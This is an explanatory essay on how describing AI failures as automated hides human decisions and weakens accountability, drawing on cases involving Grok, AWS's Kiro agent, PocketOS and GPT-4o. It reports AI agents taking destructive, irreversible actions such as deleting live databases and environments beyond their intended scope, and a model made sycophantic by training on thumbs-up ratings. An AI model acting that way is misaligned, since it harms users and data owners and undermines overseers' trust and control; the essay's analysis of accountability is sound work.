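# How Describing AI Failures as Automated Affects Accountability and Lab Incentives

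## What it means to say that a system caused a harm

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, companies, journalists and members of the public often describe the harm as something the system did. They say, for example, that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice or that an algorithm refused a patient's claim. Such descriptions may be true, but they name only the last step, which came after people trained, tested and sold the system, connected it to a company's records and decided whether anyone would monitor it. *Automated framing* is a description of a harm that names the system as its cause and leaves out the human decisions behind it.

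Critics of describing AI failures as automated fear that when nobody appears responsible for a harm, nobody has a reason to explain it, pay for it or prevent the next one. An AI company that escaped blame this way would have less reason to spend money on safety. Others argue that modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data, so they do some things that nobody chose. In those cases, they say, it is accurate to name the system as the cause. An invented case illustrates the concepts that both sides need.

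### One deletion, six decisions

Suppose an online shop uses an *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending email, as well as producing text. The agent answers customers, issues refunds and changes records. It runs on a model that an AI lab trained and the shop pays to use. The lab is the *developer* (the organisation that builds or trains a system), and the shop is the *deployer* (the organisation that puts it to use). A customer asks the agent to remove an old delivery address. The agent deletes her whole account, including six years of order history and £140 of store credit.

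Behind that output lies a *decision chain*, the sequence of human choices that made it possible.

| Decision | Who made it | What they chose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The lab's training team | Rewarded the model for finishing requests quickly, and hardly at all for asking a question first |
| Testing | The lab's evaluation team | Ran 100,000 simulated support conversations, found ten wrongful deletions and accepted that rate |
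| Release | The lab's management | Sold the model for customer service, with the test result deep in the technical documentation |
| Permissions | A software engineer at the shop | Gave the agent the command that deletes accounts, with no confirmation step |
| Supervision | The shop's head of operations | Assigned nobody to review deletions |
| Response to early reports | The shop's customer-service manager | Closed three similar complaints in the previous month as glitches |

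A local reporter could write the event up like this:

> The shop's AI support agent deleted a customer's account on Tuesday after misreading a request to remove an old address. She lost six years of order history and £140 in credit. The shop has apologised and is working on a fix.

Or like this:

> A customer lost six years of order history and £140 in credit on Tuesday because the shop had let its AI support agent delete accounts without confirmation or review. The shop had closed three similar complaints in the previous month. The lab that trained the agent's model had rewarded it for speed, seen it delete the wrong records in tests, and sold it for customer service anyway.

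Both reports are true. The first is automated framing. The second has a slant of its own, most obviously in the word "anyway".

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides the chain differently, into five layers: the objective that people set for the system, its training, its deployment, its use, and the duty of care that continues afterwards. This scheme includes the customer, whose wording also shaped the output. The EU's AI Act separates the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of a finished AI system and from the deployer (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The shop would probably be both a system provider and a deployer, because the Act's definition of a provider covers anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name (quoted in *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026).

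Grammar accounts for part of the first report's effect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that an active verb such as "says" invites readers to treat its subject as an intentional speaker, even when the subject is ChatGPT. They suggest that grammar may strengthen anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to other things, but they don't call it a cause. *Anthropomorphic language*, wording that attributes human acts or states to a system, is separate from automated framing. "A software fault wiped the account" has no human-like verb and mentions nobody involved. "The agent decided to delete the account, using a command the shop had given it" uses the human-like verb "decided" but also mentions the shop's role.

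### What a frame does

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) described framing as selecting parts of a situation and making them more noticeable or memorable than the rest. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral fault and American support for the other side as the remedy.

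The first report of the deletion describes a malfunction caused by a misread request. The judgement is mild, since it makes little sense to reproach a program for carelessness, and the remedy is a technical fix. The second report describes a shop that exposed its customers to an error it could have blocked. The causes are the shop's choices about permissions, review and complaints and, less directly, the lab's earlier choices. Blame falls on whoever made those choices, and the obvious remedies are to take the delete command away, add a confirmation step and read complaints properly.

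Entman argued that what a frame omits can guide an audience as much as what it includes. He relied on an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble, but when told that 400 would die under it, 22 percent did. The parallel with AI failures is imperfect because Kahneman and Tversky's subjects could have worked out that 200 saved means 400 dead, whereas no reader of the first report could work out that the shop had closed three complaints. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. A reader who already distrusts the shop, for example, may think of the people the report leaves out.

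Companies sometimes attribute decisions to people rather than to the machine. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit that families of deceased patients brought in 2023 against the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. The families allege that an algorithm, nH Predict, denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew of a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth answers that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. This account mentions the reviewers but leaves out the people who chose to deploy the tool.

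### Accountability, responsibility and liability

*Accountability* is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European institutions, the political scientist Mark Bovens described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine or bad publicity. Bovens argued that if there is no possibility of consequences, the actor is merely providing information.

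An actor has to explain its own conduct. If the shop tells a consumer agency that its AI agent misread a request, it has described a program's output but has not yet accounted for its own actions. An agency with the power to ask further questions can quickly get past the automated frame by asking who gave the agent the delete command. A forum that lacks the power or curiosity to ask has only the shop's account to rely on. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who held that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Framing affects this process because a frame already suggests what caused the harm.

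A person or body is *responsible* for a harm if others can fairly blame them for it or expect them to answer for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophical accounts share three conditions: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could have known what might follow, and acted freely. The shop's customer-service manager, who had read three complaints about the same fault, seems to meet all of them. The engineer's case is harder because she controlled the permissions but may never have seen the lab's test result. Whether that excuses her depends on whether she should have looked.

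*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for a harm or put it right. It often arises from fault, but under strict liability a court can order compensation without proof that the defendant was careless.

The deletion shows that responsibility, accountability and liability can occur separately. If the shop restores the £140 the next morning because consumer law obliges it to, and says nothing more, it has discharged its liability without giving any account. If the consumer agency summons a chief executive who joined the shop last week, she is accountable for choices she had no part in. The lab's evaluation team may bear a good share of the responsibility even though no forum ever questions it and the lab's contract excludes any payment. The support worker on shift that evening, who could not have stopped the agent, may take blame that belongs elsewhere. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls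 this position a *moral crumple zone*.

### Four barriers, before and after machine learning

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited these barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

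*Many hands* refers to the difficulty of working out whom to blame when many people contributed to a product. The most visible cause of an accident is often far removed from the decision that mattered. A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causes including software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports, which are similar to those on the shop's list. Bovens observed that forums can get round the difficulty by holding the organisation itself to account and leaving it to sort out its own staff. A court could therefore order the shop to pay without choosing between the engineer and the manager. It would still have to divide responsibility between the shop and the lab,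 and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that no single entity controls the whole AI supply chain.

*Bugs* become a barrier to accountability when developers present errors as an unavoidable part of any large program, for which nobody is at fault. But better debugging tools can make a previously unavoidable error preventable, and failing to prevent it can then be negligent.

The *computer as scapegoat* is essentially the same idea as automated framing. People who have found one explanation for an injury tend to look less hard for others, and a computer is a convenient explanation because it now does work once done by a person they would have blamed. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which helped cause the harm but intended nothing.

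*Ownership without liability* describes companies that claim strong property rights in software while disclaiming, in licences and terms of service, responsibility for the harm it does. Cooper and colleagues add that firms invoke trade secrecy to keep independent auditors out. Such secrecy also matters for the two news reports, because the reporter could write the second only with access to the lab's training choices and the shop's complaint log, and both companies might refuse to hand them over. Some press reports may therefore describe failures as automated simply because reporters lack the documents to say more.

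Nissenbaum was writing in 1996 about programs whose rules people had typed in, so an investigator could hope to find the faulty line and the person who wrote it. The shop's agent contains no line instructing it to delete an account when a customer mentions an old address; the behaviour emerged from training. This makes the excuse that bugs are inevitable more plausible than it was then, because error is part of how the method works. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector with 94% accuracy, whose makers can treat every missed tumour as falling within the expected margin of error, even though they decided to accept that margin. More people's choices also contribute to a failure, since a company that builds on somebody else's trained model takes on all the choices already built into it.

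Hilbert addresses the problem of unpredictability by comparing a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The manufacturer of a fair die does not choose how any roll will land, but does choose the number of faces and their balance. The lab's test found a rate of one wrongful deletion in 10,000 conversations. If that rate holds and the shop handles 50,000 conversations a month, it should expect about five wrongful deletions each month. Nobody chose this particular customer, but the lab and the shop together accepted that some number of customers would be affected, even if neither calculated how many. On this view, the parties are responsible for their choice of odds, and their responsibility grows with what each knew, or should have known, about them.

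Killoran and Park reach a similar position by a different argument. They note that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace a failure completely, but people in those fields remain answerable for design and deployment. Unlike the older literature, they do not think blaming the machine is always a mistake. A customer who complains that the system would not let her stop a process is wrong if she thinks a program can be morally at fault, but her complaint is good evidence that someone designed the process without a way to stop it. The same words would be less excusable in a press statement from the shop.

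Hilbert goes further, holding that in present systems the chain of human intention never breaks. This is close to true by definition, since people build and run every such machine, but a decision can contribute to a harm without being a bad one. The example could be changed so that the lab found no wrongful deletions in a million varied tests, the shop required confirmation, a member of staff checked each deletion, and no customer had ever complained. Five of the six decisions would remain (with no complaints, there would be no early reports to respond to), but it would be much harder to say which of them anyone should have made differently. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called the resulting lack of anyone to hold responsible a *responsibility gap*. If such gaps exist, "the AI deleted the account" leaves out far less in those cases than in the original example.

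### From a statement to a safety budget

Critics of describing AI failures as automated claim that it sets off a chain of effects. A company publicly attributes a harm to its system. News reports repeat the attribution, and readers blame the system instead of the company. Courts and regulators then demand less of the company, either because they face less public pressure or because the same account persuades them. Because the company faces weaker consequences, it spends less on safety than it otherwise would.

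Every step in the charge could be wrong. A reporter may find the three closed complaints, and readers may blame the shop however the report is worded. Courts can compel documents however a newspaper words its headline. Even a lab that escapes public blame may lose the shop's business, and spend money on testing for that reason alone. The charge therefore needs evidence at each step, beginning with what companies say when their systems fail.

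## How companies explain AI failures

The shop in the invented case could give the customer several true explanations for her lost account. Each points to a different cause and covers different parts of the decision chain.

| Where the company places the cause | What the shop could say | Decisions covered | Decisions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technical fault | "Our account software lacked a confirmation step." | Permissions, but not who set them | The lab's training, testing and release; the shop's supervision and closed complaints |
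| An employee or operator | "An engineer gave the agent a command it should not have had." | Permissions | The same five |
| A user or supplier | "The customer's request was unclear," or "The lab sold us a model that deletes records." | None if the shop blames the customer; some of the lab's if it blames the lab | All of the shop's own |
| The model's behaviour | "The agent misread a request." | None | All six |

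A company that blames a technical fault or the model's behaviour is usually describing the failure as automated. Blaming an engineer, a customer or a supplier instead identifies a person or another company, but it can leave out just as much. For example, blaming an engineer doesn't explain why one person's mistake could do so much damage. Companies often mix these explanations, or move from one to another as the facts come out.

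### xAI and the code update

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", an explanation that blames the model's behaviour and, by implication, the users who exploited it. It cannot account for all of the posts, because Grok produced some of its Nazi references without any prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

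xAI gave a fuller explanation late on Friday 11 July, on the same X account where Grok was generating remarks of its own about the affair. The company apologised and traced the posts to an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours. The update had added "deprecated" instructions, meaning old ones that xAI no longer intended to use. xAI emphasised that the update was "independent of the underlying language model", in the wording that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced, and put the instructions down to an "unintended action".

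xAI said it had run experiments to find out which instructions were responsible, and it published three. One described Grok as a bot that tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human", keep the exchange engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contained. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging, and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

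xAI was therefore quite specific about the text of the update, but it gave almost no information about the people behind it. In its central sentence, "an update to an upstream code path for @grok was implemented", the passive verb leaves out whoever implemented it. Yet somebody wrote those three lines, in ordinary English and for a fairly obvious purpose, and somebody left them in the code after xAI had stopped using them. An engineer must have prepared the update. In most software companies a second engineer would have reviewed it, and xAI's management could have required its own approval for any change to the chatbot's manner. xAI did not say who approved the update, whether anyone had to, or whether anyone tested it first.

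xAI said it noticed the undesired replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. An update that ran for 16 hours from 11 p.m. would have stayed live until about 3 p.m. If both times are Pacific, Grok kept posting for at least three hours after staff knew something was wrong, and xAI did not discuss the decision to leave it running.

Grok's political incorrectness was partly deliberate. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line is not among the three xAI blamed, and how much it contributed remains unclear. But xAI had openly asked for similar behaviour only days before the update it called unintended.

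xAI's claim that the update was independent of the language model is narrowly correct. The Decoder described the faulty text as part of Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and changing a prompt does not alter the trained model. But the replies depended on both the prompt and the model. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a model with different training might have followed them by being merely rude. xAI's phrase leaves out the company's decisions about training and testing. It also suggests that the model needs no repair, which benefits xAI because the model is its main product. xAI said that it had removed the old code and reworked the system, and that it would publish the new system prompt, which would at least let outsiders check the new instructions.

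### Amazon and the engineer's permissions

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, in December 2025. The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon built, uses internally and sells by subscription. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had determined it should "delete and recreate the environment" (the live setup in which the service ran). According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

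Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event had affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) quotes the company calling AI tools' involvement a "coincidence". Amazon explained that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this employee had "broader permissions than expected", which made it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

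These accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. An engineer may have had excessive permissions, and Kiro may have used them to delete something it should have left alone. The Financial Times's sources emphasised the agent's action and the lack of supervision, while Amazon emphasised the permissions.

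"User error" is still an odd description, because the user was an Amazon employee. Amazon had also developed and deployed the agent and run the permissions system. In its explanation, Amazon did not say who had given the role such wide access or why that access let Kiro skip its usual checks, which according to Gizmodo include approval by two people. It also did not mention the pressure to use the tool. Engadget reported that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use and was tracking adoption closely.

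Amazon blamed an individual's configuration, but it responded by changing a rule that applied to everyone. It said it had added "numerous safeguards" and specified one, mandatory peer review for production access, which means a colleague must check before anyone gets access to live systems. This review was presumably not mandatory before. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at another company, told TechTarget that nobody should have had that much access without peer review, with or without AI.

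Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. This is right about access, since a role with too many permissions is dangerous in anyone's hands. But it does not settle whether a human engineer with the same permissions would have deleted a live environment to solve the problem. A single outage cannot show whether agents do so more often than people, but if they do, the AI mattered even though the role was misconfigured.

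A second dispute followed in March, over outages on Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed the Financial Times's finding that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference was deleted before staff were due to meet to discuss it. Whoever deleted it may have been correcting a mistake, so the deletion doesn't prove that the first draft was right. Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

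Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with an AI tool giving bad advice. Unlike in February, it conceded that its own systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact" than it should have. It did not say who had connected the tool to an outdated wiki. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, had told staff that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, according to documents CNBC obtained. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

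### Who gains from blaming the agent

Amazon's readiness to blame an engineer makes commercial sense. The fault is local and easy to fix if one employee had the wrong permissions, but every customer who pays for Kiro has reason to worry if it deletes live systems on its own. GeekWire observed that a story about AI-caused outages was particularly unwelcome to Amazon because the company sells such agents. Last Week in AWS, a commentary newsletter, noted that Amazon normally reports an outage with a terse notice and perhaps a technical summary, but published two rebuttals in three weeks after people suggested that AI was involved.

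A company that uses an agent it didn't build has the opposite interest. Its customers will ask why it gave a program access to their data, and saying "the agent did it" shifts attention to whoever built the agent. The company may also hope customers will forgive a machine's mistake more easily than its own.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, provided an example in April 2026, when its founder, Jer Crane, posted an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, which hosted the data. Crane wrote that when he asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes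 company's entire database* reported that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that the post had received more than 6.8 million views. PocketOS and Railway both said the data had since been restored.

Crane blamed the agent in his title, but in the text he soon blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", which he thought had made the loss inevitable. He had a point about at least one vendor, Railway, where someone had left open an old route for sending commands to its systems. Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, said that the incident involved this legacy endpoint and that Railway had since patched it, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

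PocketOS had made choices too. Crane said the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. But TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* traced the failure back to the agent's production-level access, which let it reach live data. The Freedom of the Press Foundation likewise attributed the loss partly to a decision to give an agent that access. Amazon explained the Kiro outage in a similar way, but here the explanation came from outsiders, while PocketOS emphasised something else.

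Commercial position alone does not determine how people explain an AI failure. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who ran a course website, lost its live database when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code erased it after a setup mistake on a new laptop. Like Crane, he was using another company's agent and could have blamed it. Instead, he wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the incentives behind Amazon's and Crane's explanations are fairly clear.

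### OpenAI and "the wrong call"

OpenAI sells its models, so the same reasoning would predict that it blames someone else when a model misbehaves. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

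OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that desirable qualities such as supportiveness can have unintended side effects. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called this post "relatively thin". On 2 May OpenAI published a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025) compared to a good outage postmortem, the detailed review that engineers write after a system fails.

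The longer post covers most of the chain of decisions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score used in training to make some responses more likely and others less likely. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had together weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check.

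OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The model did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that it "decided to launch the model due to the positive signals" from users despite the testers' concerns, and it called this "the wrong call".

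OpenAI's sentence identifies who made the decision and why, unlike a statement that an update "was implemented". The company had also admitted that there was evidence against the decision. It wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility", rather than blaming them for rewarding flattery. OpenAI said its staff monitored the new version for two days, changed the system prompt late on the Sunday and began a full rollback on the Monday, which took about 24 hours. Among other changes, it promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

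OpenAI did not identify the person or committee that overrode the testers, explain why its release process did not yet use its research on related problems, or say whether a deadline influenced the launch. OpenAI can defensibly use "we", since an organisation can answer for its staff, but it also chose which questions to answer. In Bovens's terms, it explained and justified its conduct without facing a forum that could question it or impose consequences.

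Candour may also have been fairly easy in this case, because OpenAI could undo the update in a day and there was no engineer with unusual permissions to blame. Still, the post shows that companies can give this kind of account of a learned system. OpenAI could say which choices it had made and which it regretted, even though it could not fully predict how its training changes would combine.

### How rarely companies volunteer an explanation

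xAI, Amazon and OpenAI were all under heavy public scrutiny when they published their statements. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked at a much wider range of cases. The three Cambridge researchers analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported AI harms that draws mainly on news articles. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that they consider responses to an incident. The tag was meant for official statements from the developer or deployer.

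Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports from only 48 incidents. They read the reports and found that only five, about 3 percent, were official statements the responsible organisation had volunteered. (One sentence in the paper gives the total number of reports as 64, but only 163 fits its other percentages.) One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Another was a field report about a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. In all five cases, the organisation had little room for denial and promised to learn, but did not say what it had learned or would do differently.

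Other tagged reports contained indirect statements, which companies made in response to journalists or regulators. These often blamed a user or a supplier. When Sports Illustrated was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said that an outside company had supplied the articles and had assured it that humans wrote them. This response leaves out the publisher's decision to rely on that assurance and print the articles. When a sepsis prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The response did not mention the developer's decision to advertise the lower error rate.

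Companies comment publicly on AI failures more often than the figure of five might suggest. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from a similar collection, the AIAAIC repository, and found a public statement by a responsible party in 51 percent of them. They counted denials, justifications and apologies, whereas Richards and colleagues looked for official statements that companies had volunteered. Xiao and colleagues' figures are approximate because they used a language model to classify the incidents, and it agreed with human coders on 87 percent of actions in a test sample. They found remedies much less often than statements, with compensation in 6 percent of incidents and the withdrawal of a product or feature in 4 percent.

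Richards and colleagues found no tendency for companies to respond more often when it was clear which company to ask. Incidents in which a single known organisation had both developed and deployed the system made up 45 percent of the database but only 33 percent of the incidents with tagged responses. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown made up 9.4 percent of the database and 29 percent of the incidents with tagged responses.

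This comparison supports only a modest conclusion, that identifying a company is not enough to make it respond. Most of the incidents with unknown culprits involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, parents, schools and legislators. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a high school in New Jersey, for example, parents organised meetings and state politicians promised a new law. The public reaction was strong, but no developer had explained anything. Pressure from a body with legal powers seemed to help more, though the evidence comes from just seven incidents. Where large technology companies had harmed their own users, Richards and colleagues found that the companies engaged seriously when a regulator had jurisdiction and only superficially, if at all, when none did.

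The database also has a strong sampling bias, which the researchers acknowledge. Almost all of its reports are from English-language media, and journalists favour surprising or controversial events. A few people, most of them current or former editors of the database, submit a large share of the reports. One of them told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. A company's statement is counted only if someone submits it and an editor tags it. The percentages therefore describe the AIID's contents and cannot show how often companies in general explain their failures.

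Incident collections can also repeat one side of a disputed explanation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. The summary in *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes at least two AWS outages to "unauthorized changes" by Kiro. It notes that Amazon blamed user error, but adds that the tool's autonomous actions were "central to the events". Amazon denied that a second AWS outage had occurred, and its whole defence was that the engineer's role had overly broad permissions. Anyone counting causes from the summary would record an autonomous agent, and would need the original reports to learn about the permissions.

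## How news reports repeat or correct the explanation

Companies volunteer few explanations when their AI systems fail, so journalists piece together an account from officials, experts, leaked documents and sometimes text the AI generated. The journalists' wording determines how much readers learn about the decisions that led to the failure. Headlines leave out the most because they rarely have room to name more than one or two actors.

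Reports on two events show the range of such coverage. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X had Grok, xAI's chatbot, alter photographs to make women and children appear undressed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

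### How a sentence loses its people

The simplest way to leave people out of a sentence is to make the AI its subject. The headline of Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) does this with Claude, Anthropic's model. The column's opening lines identify the user as US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. According to the Wall Street Journal, it had used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification.

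A passive verb without an agent has a similar effect. Gizmodo's headline *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* leaves out who blamed the data and who let it go out of date. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) instead named the American military, arguing that its use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The agent named in a passive sentence may be software rather than a person, as in the headline of O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). O'Connor is more careful in the article itself, conceding that "Not all the blame can be put on the machine". The article quotes Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, who pointed to procurement, saying that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians in their AI tools and so don't get them.

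Nouns can also leave out who was involved. "Safeguard lapses" doesn't mention the people who designed and tested the safeguards, and "human error" indicates that people were involved without identifying them.

Verbs of speech, such as "says", "admitted" and "apologised", cause a different problem because they present the system as a witness. While "deleted" only describes what a program did, "admitted" implies that the program knows what happened and can own up to it. A reporter who quotes a chatbot this way also appears to have obtained a comment, so readers may not notice that the company gave none.

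A headline can mention the people involved in a few words. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) ran under a headline stating that the "U.S. Military Fired Missile at Elementary School in Iran". The Decoder's headline, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, mentions both the software and its user.

### Grok's "apology"

On 28 December 2025 Grok generated and posted a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. Another user then told it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok produced a note, signed with its own name, that expressed deep regret, referred to "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

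Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* pointed out that other prompts had produced very different notes. When a user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok generated text dismissing the image as "just pixels" and telling critics to log off. Several users had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a Star Wars character.

Many news organisations nevertheless reported the heartfelt version, or similar text from Grok, as a response to the scandal. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, collected examples. Newsweek's headline began "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes", and CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the issue. Engadget put "apology" in quotation marks but attributed it to "the bot itself".

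xAI had not apologised. When Reuters asked it for comment, an automatic reply came back: "Legacy Media Lies". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that the company could not be reached and that the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk contained no official acknowledgement.

Both The Present Age and Techdirt argued that a language model cannot apologise, because it only generates plausible text and does not understand what it did. Whether or not that is true, the headlines were at fault for reporting that xAI was reviewing the incident or fixing the problem when nobody at the company had said so. A reporter would not print such claims on the word of a junior employee who had no authority to speak for xAI and had written them because a stranger asked for an apology. The claims also looked doubtful within days. WIRED's reporters, whom Techdirt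 quoted, counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok had published in under five minutes.

The mistake was easier to make because xAI had posted its real apology of July 2025 on Grok's account. But even reporters who knew the new apology was generated text sometimes used a misleading verb. Ars Technica explained that a user had requested the apology and that xAI had not posted it, but still wrote in its opening sentence that Grok had "admitted" generating the images.

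Reuters later changed its headline and added more reporting, though the old wording remained in the article's web address. A few changes to the original headline can restore much of what it left out.

| Headline | What the new wording restores |
|---|---|
| "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing' on X" | (Reuters' original) |
| Grok, prompted by X user, generates text blaming safeguard lapses for images of minors | The person who asked for the text |
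| xAI replies "Legacy Media Lies" to questions about Grok's sexualised images of minors | The company and the only answer it gave |
| X users had Grok sexualise images of minors; xAI replies "Legacy Media Lies" | The people who asked for the images |
| xAI built Grok to be "less restricted"; users had it sexualise images of minors | An earlier design decision |

The third version drops "safeguard lapses" because nobody at xAI had said there were any. The phrase gave a cause for the harm, but it came from AI-generated text.

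The last version needs more evidence than the others because placing a design decision next to a harm implies that the decision led to the harm. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* offers some support. In the summer of 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that allowed sexually suggestive content, and Jess Weatherbed of The Verge reported that it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift even though Weatherbed had not asked for nudity. But this does not establish that the same choices produced the image of the two girls in December. A careful reporter would put the design decision in the body of the article, with the evidence for the connection.

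The newsletter itself prefers less ambitious headlines, such as "Musk's AI Company Refuses Comment After Chatbot Generates Child Abuse Images". The company is the subject of the main clause. The chatbot is the subject of the subordinate clause, which is reasonable because it did generate the images. The newsletter likewise advises reporters to ask the company for a statement and, if it refuses to give a proper one, to report the refusal.

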